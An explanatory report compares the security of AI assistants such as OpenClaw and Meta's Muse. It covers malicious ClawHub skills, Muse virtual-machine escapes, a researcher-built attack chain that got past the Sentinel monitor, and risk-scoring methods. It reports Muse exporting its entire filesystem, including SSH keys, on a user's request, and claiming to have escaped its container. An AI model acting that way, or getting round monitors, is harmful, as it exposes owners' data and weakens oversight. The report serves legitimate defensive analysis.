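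Deleting a message can leave behind information that an assistant has saved from it. If an assistant reads an email about its owner's salary and saves a summary, the summary survives when the owner deletes the email. Google's researchers call such remnants "derived knowledge" or a "ghost", according to The Korea Daily, and warn that an assistant could still pass them on. The owner may not know that the summary exists and may wrongly believe the information is gone.

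Deleting a fact leaves behind more than summaries of it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, notes that the conclusions an agent has drawn from the fact also remain, as do the fact's embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to search text by meaning. The survey describes deletion as "widely assumed to be solved" when it is not. It also found no benchmark that tests whether an agent keeps to a single privacy policy across its tools, its long-term memory, the documents it searches and its messages to other agents.

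Forcepoint proposed storing each memory with its source to defend against memory poisoning, and this might also help here. Software that recorded which email a note came from could delete both together. This would work for a note based on one message, but a description of someone's personality might draw on hundreds, and deleting one would not show which parts of the description to change.

Privacy settings give users limited control over their data. An audit described by Rijo (2026), in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, found that only six of 30 AI products let users block human review of their data. Two common standards for connecting agents, MCP for tools and A2A for other agents, have no field for a privacy preference, so they don't carry a user's advertising opt-out from one product to the next service that receives the data.

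Meta planned to offer encryption by the end of 2026 that would keep even its own staff from reading Muse users' data. The option was not yet available in early October, and this encryption would also not stop Muse from including a friend's secret in a message where it doesn't belong.

According to The Korea Daily, Google's report recommends that developers give an assistant only the information and permissions a task needs, require confirmation before it sends sensitive data, and stop it from reusing deleted information through its memory. Limiting the assistant's information is the most dependable of these measures, since an assistant can't leak a message it never read. It is also the hardest to apply to products such as Muse, which search their users' messages for ways to help.

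## Unvetted add-ons and flaws in the surrounding software

An owner can lose private data even if the assistant's model never follows an attacker's instruction. The assistant also depends on skills that strangers wrote, settings that control who can connect, and the browser and operating system of the computer it runs on. Criminals have published hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw. Security researchers, a curious user and Meta's engineers found the known weaknesses in Muse, and none of the reports describes criminals exploiting them.

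### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish one, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents.

A malicious skill can do as much damage as a successful injection. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 explains that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority. The skill can therefore use the owner's files, stored passwords and logged-in accounts without exploiting a software flaw. OWASP's agentic list covers such cases under supply chain vulnerabilities.

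In late January 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Koi (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and similar tools, and 17 were advertised as connecting the assistant to Gmail, Google Calendar or Google Drive. Their professional-looking documentation told users to first install another program, which was malware that could steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. One of the six malicious skills outside the campaign, disguised as a weather tool, stole the file in which OpenClaw kept its secret keys.

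Other teams soon produced their own counts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a count by the security company Antiy, and Unit 42 cites an estimate by Bitdefender, another security company. The papers *Technical Report* (2026) and *MalSkillBench* (2026) also collected malicious skills from ClawHub.

| Counted by | Date | Method | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Late January | Audited all 2,857 skills; a researcher validated each finding | 341 |
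| Bitdefender | Early February | Analysed skills from the platform's first weeks | About 17% of those analysed |
| Antiy | By 5 February | Traced skills to twelve publisher accounts | At least 1,184 |
| Koi | By 16 February | Continued scanning as ClawHub passed 10,700 skills | 824 |
| *Technical Report* | 2026 | Scanned a historical copy of ClawHub and confirmed some results by hand | 76 |
| *MalSkillBench* | 2026 | Collected samples from public ClawHub repositories | 703 |

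The teams used different methods, so these figures don't show a trend. The 76 skills in *Technical Report* are a minimum, because its researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. They also counted a skill again if someone republished it under another name, which attackers often did. A few publishers can therefore account for most of a total. Antiy traced 677 of its 1,184 skills to one account, and *ASTELD* attributes 354 to the single attacker it names. *ASTELD* credits Bitdefender with the count of 824, which Koi published as its own.

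Koi's two counts are easier to compare. The number of malicious skills on ClawHub more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share of the registry fell from about 12% to under 8% because the total number of skills there grew even faster.

None of the six counts measures how many people installed a malicious skill. ClawHub's download figures are a poor substitute, because the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones.

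*ASTELD* describes ClawHavoc as a new class of threat, because a skill can do harm through plain-language instructions that conventional code scanners don't recognise as malicious. *MalSkillBench* concludes that most of the real examples were old supply-chain tricks adapted to skills. In its sample, 607 of the 703 skills (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. It also found some attacks that only make sense against an agent, including two skills that rewrote the description of the agent's identity and goals. *ASTELD* is probably right about what attackers could do, but ClawHavoc mostly relied on persuading people to install ordinary malware.

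### How ClawHub responded

Koi gave ClawHub the full list of malicious skills so it could remove them. OpenClaw also adopted VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. Removing a listing prevents new installations, but an owner who already installed the skill must find and delete it. Koi released Clawdex, a tool that checks for known malicious skills before and after installation. Koi also sells companies software for controlling what their employees install, so it benefits from concern about skills.

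By June 2026, ClawHub showed results from three scanners, one of which used a language model. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined how well they worked. The registry had grown from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, which made it impractical for people to check each one. All three scanners gave a definite result for 61,990 skills, but they disagreed on 23,702 of these, or 38%.

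Disagreement does not show which scanner is right, so two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided that 69 needed a closer look. The scanners flagged an estimated 22% to 61% of such skills. These rates do not measure how much malware the scanners catch, because the reviewers also flagged skills that raised privacy or financial concerns without being malicious. The estimates apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, not to the whole registry.

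Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had no stars and no comments, so new owners have little user feedback to help them decide which ones to trust. They also found that 85% of the skills they could read contained text that suggested sensitive abilities, such as running commands, using the network or handling passwords. Many useful skills need these abilities, so having them doesn't show that a skill is dangerous.

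A skill can also cause trouble without an attacker. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) warns that a partly broken skill may return incomplete results without reporting an error. An assistant that checks a calendar through such a skill could miss half the appointments and book over them. Scanners that look for malicious content would not catch this kind of failure. The paper also found that OpenClaw had no versioned contracts for skills, meaning rules that tell developers what an update will leave unchanged.

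### Exposed installations and Moltbook

OpenClaw's owners choose who can connect to it. An installation is exposed when strangers can reach it over the internet. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, McKerchar, who heads security at the security company Sophos, cites "recent research" that found more than 30,000 exposed installations. He does not identify the researchers or their method. The figure appears to date from OpenClaw's first surge in popularity, so it is a poor estimate of the current number.

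Researchers usually make such counts by scanning internet addresses for programs that respond in a recognisable way. A response shows that the installation is reachable, but it may still require a password, so the figure of 30,000 is not a count of compromised assistants. The danger is greatest where the owner has also set up authentication incorrectly, one of the mistakes Trend Micro warns about. McKerchar points out that anyone who can message the agent has, in effect, the agent's permissions. The assistant would treat an attacker who got in this way as its owner, so the attacker would not need to hide an instruction in a web page.

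McKerchar recommends running OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. Sophos sells a monitoring service and has added OpenClaw detection to its products, but owners can keep sensitive data away from OpenClaw without buying anything, though doing so removes most of the reason to have a personal assistant.

Owners can also expose data by connecting OpenClaw to other services, such as Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. In its February 2026 comparison, Trend Micro reported that misconfigurations and unvetted skills in OpenClaw installations had exposed millions of records, including email addresses, private messages and API tokens (secret keys that give software access to an account). Trend Micro gives no separate number for Moltbook and does not describe how the records were counted or any fixes.

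An owner who locks down the computer running OpenClaw still can't remove the risk created by a service like Moltbook, because the service's operator holds whatever the agent has posted or stored there. Someone who takes the agent's token from the operator's database can act as that agent on the service until the operator cancels the token.

### Flaws in Muse's hosting

Meta delayed Muse for months to deal with security problems and acknowledged at launch that it was not immune to attack, according to Eastmoney's *AI安全漏洞潮蔓延* (2026). Four weaknesses involving the virtual machines that Muse runs on have since become public. The table separates demonstrated access from access that might have been possible.

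| Weakness | Demonstrated access | Possible access |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine escapes, August 2026 | No access to data reported | Meta's internal databases and other users' machines |
| Bug-bounty flaw, September | No theft of user data reported | The mail and files on a user's virtual machine |
| Filesystem export, September | A user obtained 6.8 GB of files from their own session | Whatever the SSH keys in the export could open, if they still worked |
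| Chain of flaws, November | Researchers extracted and changed chats and memories, then took full control of one virtual machine | The user's connected accounts |

Many virtual machines can share one physical computer, and software called a hypervisor keeps them apart. In a **virtual-machine escape**, a program inside one machine breaks through to the computer underneath or to other users' machines. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several flaws that could allow an escape in the weeks before Muse's launch on 8 September. According to internal documents and an anonymous Meta source, at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive company databases. At least one was related to a flaw that had become public in July in KVM, the Linux virtualisation software that Muse uses.

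Meta began strengthening the service on 27 August. Its teams reduced what the agents could reach and restricted the network addresses that Muse's host computers could contact. In an internal post, three Meta executives described a "sudden spike in reported KVM escapes", which could mean new reports of flaws rather than break-outs from live Muse machines. They estimated the work at a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after the launch, which came 12 days after this work began.

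The Meta source called the protections "half-baked" and told Koebler that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one person's account, and Koebler notes that a late security push is not necessarily unusual before a major launch. Meta replied that it was proud of its work on Muse's safety. Europa Press' *Meta corrigió vulnerabilidades halladas en su agente Muse con parches urgentes* (2026) adds that the company pointed to extensive internal testing, simulated attacks and its bug bounty programme, whose highest reward is for an escape of this kind.

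Later in September, an outside researcher reported a flaw through a bug-bounty program that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including emails and files. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) relays a report by The Information, which had seen an internal incident report. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2 on a five-level scale, which Reuters calls the third-highest level and Eastmoney the second-highest. Eastmoney adds that Meta later lowered the rating to SEV-3.

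Meta responded that the attack worked only if the user clicked "Allow" in a security prompt, after asking Muse to summarise information or after clicking a malicious link. The company said it would show a more prominent warning when Muse recognises that the user is about to connect to a malicious site. Requiring a click makes the attack harder, but consent fatigue weakens that protection. The new warning depends on Muse recognising the site as malicious, so it may not appear for a page that looks harmless.

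Another September flaw affected Muse's Mac app instead of its cloud machines. Malware already running on the owner's Mac could redirect dictation, give Muse instructions and steal the token that kept the owner logged in, according to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026). A Meta official called the risk low and said the company had fixed the flaw. Malware with that much access could already do a lot of harm on the Mac, but hijacking Muse could extend that harm to accounts in the cloud.

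On 22 September, a user described asking Muse to archive every file it could see and send the archive to Google Drive. *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) reports that Muse complied. The archive appeared to contain the entire filesystem of the session's Linux environment, including internal documentation, the code for Muse's integrations, memory files, agent logs and some SSH keys, which programs use to log in to other computers.

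James did not break out of the environment or see anyone else's data. Muse wrote in one message that it had escaped its container, but James treats this as unverified. James also did not establish whether the SSH keys were active or what they could open. The export is weak evidence of a breach because James received files from a machine that Meta had assigned to James. But it shows that ordinary conversation was enough to move internal files to an outside service. An attacker who hijacked Muse might be able to request the same archive, which would contain the owner's memories and logs. James reported the findings to Meta through its bug bounty programme and did not publish the archive or keys.

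The security firm NebuSec published the most serious demonstration on 20 November. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that a malicious page could change a user's conversations and stored memories and copy them to an outside server without triggering an approval prompt. The researchers then took full control of the user's virtual machine.

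*Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) outlines the three flaws that the attack combined. The first was in the browser that Muse uses for jobs such as turning a web page into a PDF, and let the page run code inside Muse's container. The second was in the Sentinel, which misclassified certain outgoing requests and let the private data through. The third was in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and let the researchers out of the container. They could then reach the credential store, saved files and Sentinel, which Muse's design kept outside the container.

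The first flaw was in the browser's code, so training Muse's model to ignore injected instructions would not have fixed it. The ability to change memories also made memory poisoning possible.

NebuSec's statement that each of Muse's controls worked as designed is hard to reconcile with the Sentinel misclassifying requests. The separation between machines did hold, and the researchers did not reach the host computer or any other user. Neither report describes them using the stored credentials to enter a connected account. Cornelißen identifies a weakness in the design, since the Sentinel ran on the same virtual machine as the container it monitored. Once the researchers controlled that machine, they could send traffic around the Sentinel. A check on a separate machine would be harder to bypass.

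NebuSec says that Muse's team fixed every flaw before publication. Meta has not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented on the research. Cornelißen writes that NebuSec found no real users affected, but The Hacker News notes that NebuSec did not address in its write-up whether anyone accessed user data before the fixes. The safer reading is that NebuSec tested the attack in a laboratory and that we don't know whether others used it earlier.

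### Self-hosted and managed failures

An OpenClaw owner's mistake, such as leaving an installation open to the internet, usually affects only that owner. But nobody can correct 30,000 such mistakes at once. If OpenClaw's developers publish a version with stricter settings, it helps only the owners who install it and don't loosen the settings again.

Meta gives each Muse user a similar virtual machine, so a flaw in one probably exists in all of them. NebuSec compromised a single machine, but the same page might have worked against any user whose assistant processed it. Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to an estimate quoted by Reuters. But Meta can repair every machine without users having to do anything. In October, it similarly suspended link sharing for everyone after shared chats turned up in public records.

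The worst possible failure is also larger for a managed assistant. An escape from one Muse machine could have exposed other users' data or Meta's own databases. A compromised OpenClaw installation has no comparable path to other owners' computers, although it could still send those owners malicious messages.

OpenClaw owners share some weak points because they use the same core software and many install skills from ClawHub. One popular malicious skill could affect thousands of owners, even if each configured their assistant carefully. The connectors that Muse writes for itself are also add-ons, but the Sentinel gives some protection if it classifies their requests correctly.

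The two products also differ in how much work an attacker has to do. NebuSec had to combine two flaws, one in the browser and one in the Linux kernel, to gain control of one Muse machine. A ClawHavoc skill did not need a software flaw, because the owner installed the malware. Muse's layers of protection made the attack more difficult, even though they all failed. Owners can add similar layers by running OpenClaw in a container or virtual machine, but they would then have to install fixes for Linux flaws themselves, including the one in KVM.

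The public record does not show which product has led to more stolen data. Criminals uploaded many skills to ClawHub, while the known attacks on Muse were by researchers. But Muse had been available for less than three months when NebuSec published its findings, and outsiders can't examine Meta's servers the way they can a public registry. Much of what is known about the pre-launch escapes comes from leaked documents. An OpenClaw owner can check which version and skills are installed, but a Muse owner must rely on NebuSec's statement about whether the November flaws are gone.

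## Scoring and documenting products side by side

Researchers have also compared products using more than incident reports. The AI Agent Index records what developers have published about their agents. The AI Risk Quadrant converts published evidence into scores, and threat models list the ways an attacker could harm a particular system. Neither the Index nor the Quadrant involved attacking the products, so their results don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

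### How the AI Agent Index chose its agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The team, mostly from universities, used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, checked other published lists, and consulted two experts on Chinese products.

Each agent had to meet four tests of agency. It had to do most of a task independently, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, make changes outside the chat, and handle loosely worded requests. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming. The agent or its developer had to be prominent by at least one measure, such as 10,000 searches for the agent or a company value of $1 billion.

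These rules favour large companies and established products. The Index covers ChatGPT agent but not OpenClaw, which was new at the time and not among the 95 candidates. Claude Cowork, Muse and dots launched after the cutoff.

The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, including its model, memory, approval rules, sandboxing and safety tests. They used only public material and correspondence with developers. Seven of them filled in the entries, each handling certain categories for all 30 agents, which made consistent judgments more likely. Another annotator reviewed each entry, and the team discussed the 37 of 1,350 entries on which reviewers disagreed. Developers had four weeks to send corrections. About a quarter replied in some form, but only four out of 30 provided substantive comments.

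The Index describes autonomy by what remains for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Operator | Helps when the user asks |
| **L2** | Collaborator | Works independently on its own share of the tasks |
| **L3** | Consultant | Takes the initiative over longer periods |
| **L4** | Approver | Involves the user only when it meets an obstacle |
| **L5** | Observer | Offers the user no way to take part |

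Chat agents generally work at L1 to L3, and browser agents at L4 or L5. Enterprise agents, which companies build to automate their own work, are at L1 or L2 while someone designs them. Once deployed, they often work at L3 to L5, and an event such as a new email can start them without anyone present.

Many products do not fit neatly into these ranges. Staufer and colleagues class ChatGPT agent as a chat agent but place it at L2 to L4, because it can answer a question or carry out a task on a website from the same chat window. They warn that users may not anticipate when a request will have real consequences. They place Perplexity's browser, Comet, at L4 to L5 because it continues without approval once it has started a task.

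### Missing documentation and missing safeguards

Of the 13 agents described on the AI Agent Index website as having "frontier levels of autonomy", only four disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. These are presumably the four that, according to the paper, have agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Even this small number depends on what counts as an evaluation of an agent. In a case study of ChatGPT agent, Staufer and colleagues write that only that product and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have dedicated agent cards. Their entry for Claude Code instead cites the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, which includes a section on the misuse of agents. Tests of a model are useful, but they may not cover the tools, memory and permissions that a product adds.

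Despite the low number, the other nine agents may have safeguards, and their developers may have tested them. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. Of the 240 entries on safety, eight for each agent, 135 had no public information. Information was missing from 66% of these entries for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents.

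A developer might have run tests and kept the results private, or withheld details of its defences because attackers could use them. It might also have published this information in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two the researchers covered. The researchers found a published safety framework for only one of the five Chinese developers, and they caution that this may reflect differences in documentation.

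Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one. A buyer can therefore check more of Anthropic's claims, but the researchers did not test whether Claude Code's defences worked better, so its fuller documentation is not proof of better security. Claude Code was also one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Its popularity may have encouraged both fuller documentation and closer scrutiny.

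Missing information is still a problem for buyers, because they can't judge a safeguard that nobody has described. They can use the Index to find questions to ask the developer.

### How the AI Risk Quadrant calculates a score

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) published scores for 100 agents in June in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*. The scores are based on makers' documents, public vulnerability records and outside research. AI systems gather the evidence, assign the scores and review them. People then check any results the systems flag and approve the final set.

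Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains the three scales:

- **Attack surface** runs from 1 to 10, and higher is worse. It combines ten factors, including outside data, memory and tools. Each factor starts with 0 to 4 points for the agent's design and gains up to 2 more if there is published evidence of attacks on that product, with a maximum of 5. Tools carry the most weight, at 15%. Any agent with all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta scores at least 4.8.
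- **Blast radius** also runs from 1 to 10, and higher is worse. Its six factors cover running code, reaching files, using the network, using credentials, acting without approval and deploying software.
- **Defence controls** run from 0 to 15, and higher is better. They cover checks on inputs, isolation, limits on actions, checks on outputs and monitoring, with up to 3 points each. A defence can earn 3 points only if outsiders can verify it, and the maker's own technical documentation can earn at most 2.

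The scores describe an agent's documented default settings. Optional protections appear in its profile but do not improve its score.

Adversa AI's profile of Claude Cowork shows how the calculation works:

| Scale | Scores for Claude Cowork | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack surface** | 3 for eight factors; 2 for memory and reasoning | Weighted average of 2.82 out of 5, which becomes 5.64 out of 10 |
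| **Blast radius** | 3 for five factors; 1 for deploying software | Weighted average of 2.70 out of 4, which becomes 6.75 out of 10 |
| **Defence controls** | 1 each for input checks and limits on actions; 0 for the other three | 2 out of 15 |

Cowork scored zero for monitoring because Anthropic's guide for administrators stated that its audit logs did not cover Cowork. A company investigating a leaked document might therefore have lacked a central record of what Cowork had read and sent.

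With A for attack surface, B for blast radius and D for defence controls, the overall score is:

B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

For Cowork, the part of the formula after B comes to about 0.621. Multiplying this by the blast radius of 6.75 gives 4.19.

Adversa AI considers an agent's defences adequate at a score of 7. At exactly that score, the agent's attack surface has no effect and its overall score equals its blast radius. A larger attack surface lowers the overall score if the defence score is below 7 and raises it if the defence score is above 7.

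Adversa AI describes its overall score as a measure of "AI Risk Appetite", meaning how much capability an organisation can adopt given the agent's defences. A higher score is meant to be better, but it does not mean that an agent is less dangerous, because the formula treats blast radius as useful capability. If two agents have the same attack surface and defences, but one could do twice as much damage on Adversa AI's scale, that agent gets twice the overall score. The score might suit a company looking for a powerful agent, but it would mislead someone who wants to limit the harm from a hijacked assistant.

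### Published scores for OpenClaw and other assistants

The table adds four more products, all profiled by Adversa AI, in order of overall score. *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks* and *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks* cover the two assistants that Trend Micro compared. A separate profile, also titled *ChatGPT Agent Security Risks*, covers ordinary ChatGPT. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Agent Security Risks* covers software that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox and blocks outgoing network traffic unless the owner allows it.

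| Product | Attack surface (higher is worse) | Blast radius (higher is worse) | Defence controls (higher is better) | Overall score | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 4.80 | 4.63 | 9 | 5.28 | Tight Operators |
| ChatGPT | 6.38 | 5.50 | 6 | 5.06 | Exposed Giants |
| NemoClaw | 8.18 | 5.88 | 4 | 4.32 | Exposed Giants |
| OpenClaw | 8.58 | 9.25 | 1 | 4.24 | Exposed Giants |
| Claude Cowork | 5.64 | 6.75 | 2 | 4.19 | Exposed Giants |

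An agent's quadrant depends only on its scores for attack surface and defence. Exposed Giants, which make up 40% of the 100 agents, score at least 5 for attack surface and below 7 for defence. Tight Operators have a smaller attack surface and stronger defences.

Adversa AI rates OpenClaw worse than Claude Cowork on all three scales, but OpenClaw's overall score is slightly better because a larger blast radius raises the score. OpenClaw's weak defences and large attack surface reduce its multiplier to about 0.458, compared with Cowork's 0.621, but the formula then multiplies this by a blast radius of 9.25, compared with 6.75 for Cowork.

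The same problem hides most of the benefit of NemoClaw's sandbox. NemoClaw scores three points higher for defence than ordinary OpenClaw, and its blast radius is more than a third smaller. Both are large improvements for anyone worried about a hijacked assistant. But the formula counts the smaller blast radius against NemoClaw, so its overall score is only 0.08 higher. The three separate scores are therefore much more informative than the overall one.

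OpenClaw's attack surface score also reflects how closely researchers have examined it. An agent with no published evidence of attacks can't score above 8, because each factor's design score stops at 4 out of a possible 5. OpenClaw scores 8.58. Its profile lists nine vulnerabilities. Its developers had fixed all nine by late April, but fixes don't lower the score. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that heavy scrutiny can make an agent look more vulnerable, and advise readers to treat a clean record "as unexamined, not safe".

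Adversa AI seems to have applied its rules for published attacks inconsistently when scoring ChatGPT agent. It added no points because it found no matching entries in vulnerability registries, although its rules also add points for attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Much of the research it cites concerns ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and the rules exclude evidence about other products. Yet Adversa AI used a demonstration on Atlas to justify ChatGPT agent's low score for output checks. Counting the Atlas research consistently might not change the final attack surface score, since the minimum for agents with the lethal trifecta had already raised it from 3.80 to 4.80.

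Some errors also remained after the review. The ChatGPT agent profile gives the overall score as 5.28 in one place and 3.78 in another, and only 5.28 fits the published formula. All five profiles label the overall result "High", but on Adversa AI's own scale ChatGPT agent's score means low risk and Cowork's means medium risk. Neelou and colleagues also write that no agent they scored has a prompt-injection classifier on by default, but according to the Cowork profile, Anthropic has one for screenshots.

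Adversa AI, a security vendor, leads the project. The project's profiles recommend external injection filters and tools that inspect outgoing data, which are the kinds of products security companies sell. Contributors include staff from Cisco and CrowdStrike, which also sell security products, as well as people from NIST and OWASP. Adversa AI has published its formula, weights and reasons, so readers can check the arithmetic and challenge individual scores. The weights are still judgements, and Adversa AI accepts that two people could score the same agent differently.

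### Threat models of ChatGPT and OpenClaw

A threat model describes what an attacker could do to a system, given its design, and how serious the result would be. Mathew uses this approach to compare ChatGPT with OpenClaw in *From Conversation to Command Execution* (February 2026). The paper examines each system's security architecture, models the threats to it and rates the risks qualitatively. It presents the comparison as a matrix, along with possible defences, to help organisations decide how to deploy the systems safely.

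Mathew calls the method the "Structured Threat Reduction Inventory". This may refer to STRIDE, a widely used method that sorts threats into six types: impersonation, tampering, denying responsibility for an action, information disclosure, denial of service and gaining extra privileges. An attacker who pretends to be OpenClaw's owner would fall under impersonation, and one who edits OpenClaw's memory would fall under tampering.

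The paper's main argument is that autonomous agents turn weaknesses in how a system handles information into threats to the computer itself. An injected instruction might make a chatbot give a false answer, while the same text could make OpenClaw run a harmful command on its owner's machine. Neelou and colleagues similarly describe leaked data as the worst case for a cloud assistant and a compromised machine as the worst case for a self-hosted one.

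However, Mathew's paper treats ChatGPT as a conversational system in the cloud and OpenClaw as an autonomous agent on the user's machine. Comparing them can't show how much of the extra risk comes from autonomy and how much from where the software runs. ChatGPT agent would help separate the two, because it acts for its user but runs on OpenAI's computers. An attacker who hijacked it could misuse a connected mailbox without reaching the user's laptop.

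The contrast is also less sharp than it once was. According to Adversa AI's profile, ordinary ChatGPT can browse the web, run code, remember past sessions and connect to outside accounts. Some of the threats Mathew associates with agents may therefore apply to it too, although its code runs in the cloud.

Qualitative ratings are easier to read than a formula, but the same word can mean different things in different threat models. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) examines OpenClaw's code layer by layer and rates prompt injection through messaging apps as critical. The threat model in OpenClaw's own documentation instead rates the risk that remains after existing defences. It rates attackers scanning the internet for installations as a medium risk, partly because OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. An owner who changes that setting may face a higher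 risk.

OpenClaw's developers have an interest in showing that their defences work, but they also know the code well. Huang is outside the project but contributed to the AI Risk Quadrant, so agreement between Huang's assessment of OpenClaw and the Quadrant's is not fully independent confirmation.

According to Adversa AI, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores individual vulnerabilities, while the Quadrant scores whole agents. A developer might use such a system to decide which flaw to fix first, but comparing one flaw in each of two products would not show which product is safer overall. AIVSS also has its own list of ten core risks, separate from OWASP's agentic Top 10. It includes "Agent Untraceability", which has no entry of its own in the Top 10.

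### Where the methods agree and disagree

The Index and the Quadrant largely agree about ChatGPT agent. Both describe an agent that runs on a virtual computer in the cloud, has limited network access from its command line, and asks before taking sensitive actions. But their agreement is weak confirmation because both rely on OpenAI's documents. If those documents describe a safeguard that fails in practice, both accounts could repeat the mistake.

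The two autonomy ratings for ChatGPT agent are also closer than they look. The Index places it at L2 to L4 out of five levels, while Trend Micro's Digital Assistant Framework places it at level 1 on a scale that stops at 2. Both ratings fit an agent that does much of the work and asks for approval at important steps.

Trend Micro found that ChatGPT agent's new capabilities increased its risks compared with ordinary ChatGPT, while Adversa AI gives the agent a smaller attack surface, a smaller blast radius and better defences. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from the version of ChatGPT used in each comparison. Trend Micro started with an earlier chatbot that could give instructions but not carry them out. By the time of Adversa AI's assessment, ChatGPT had its own memory, code execution and connectors, but the ChatGPT agent profile still describes the agent as it was at launch, with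 its memory off.

The comparisons all treat OpenClaw as riskier than OpenAI's products, but for different reasons. Trend Micro emphasises its autonomy and lack of mandatory approval, Mathew its ability to affect the computer, and Adversa AI its weak default protections. According to Adversa AI, OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, and a default mode called "YOLO" lets commands run without approval. Owners can change both settings, so the published score would poorly describe a carefully configured installation.

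Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring every agent twice, once as the maker ships it and once as the customer configures it. They found that an agent's two scores can differ by more than the average scores of whole classes of agent do. However, the published profiles score only the default version. NemoClaw gives some idea of what isolation can achieve, but Adversa AI limited NemoClaw's scores because the software was not yet in production. OpenClaw's second major version came out after the June report.

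The sources disagree most about Claude Cowork. Adversa AI gives it 2 out of 15 for defence, but no browser attack on Cowork succeeded in Anthropic's September tests with auto mode on. The results differ partly because Adversa AI's profile does not reflect Cowork's move to the cloud in July or any later changes to its injection checks.

The two results also measure different things. Anthropic tested whether instructions planted in web pages achieved an attacker's aim, while Adversa AI looked for documented protections, including audit logs, which do not help stop an injection. A model that became much better at ignoring attackers would barely change its attack surface score, because the reasoning factor, which covers resistance to manipulation, has a weight of 8%. An improvement of one point on that factor would lower the score by only 0.16. Anthropic's test does not measure access, so it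 would give the same result whether Cowork could reach one folder or its owner's entire mailbox.
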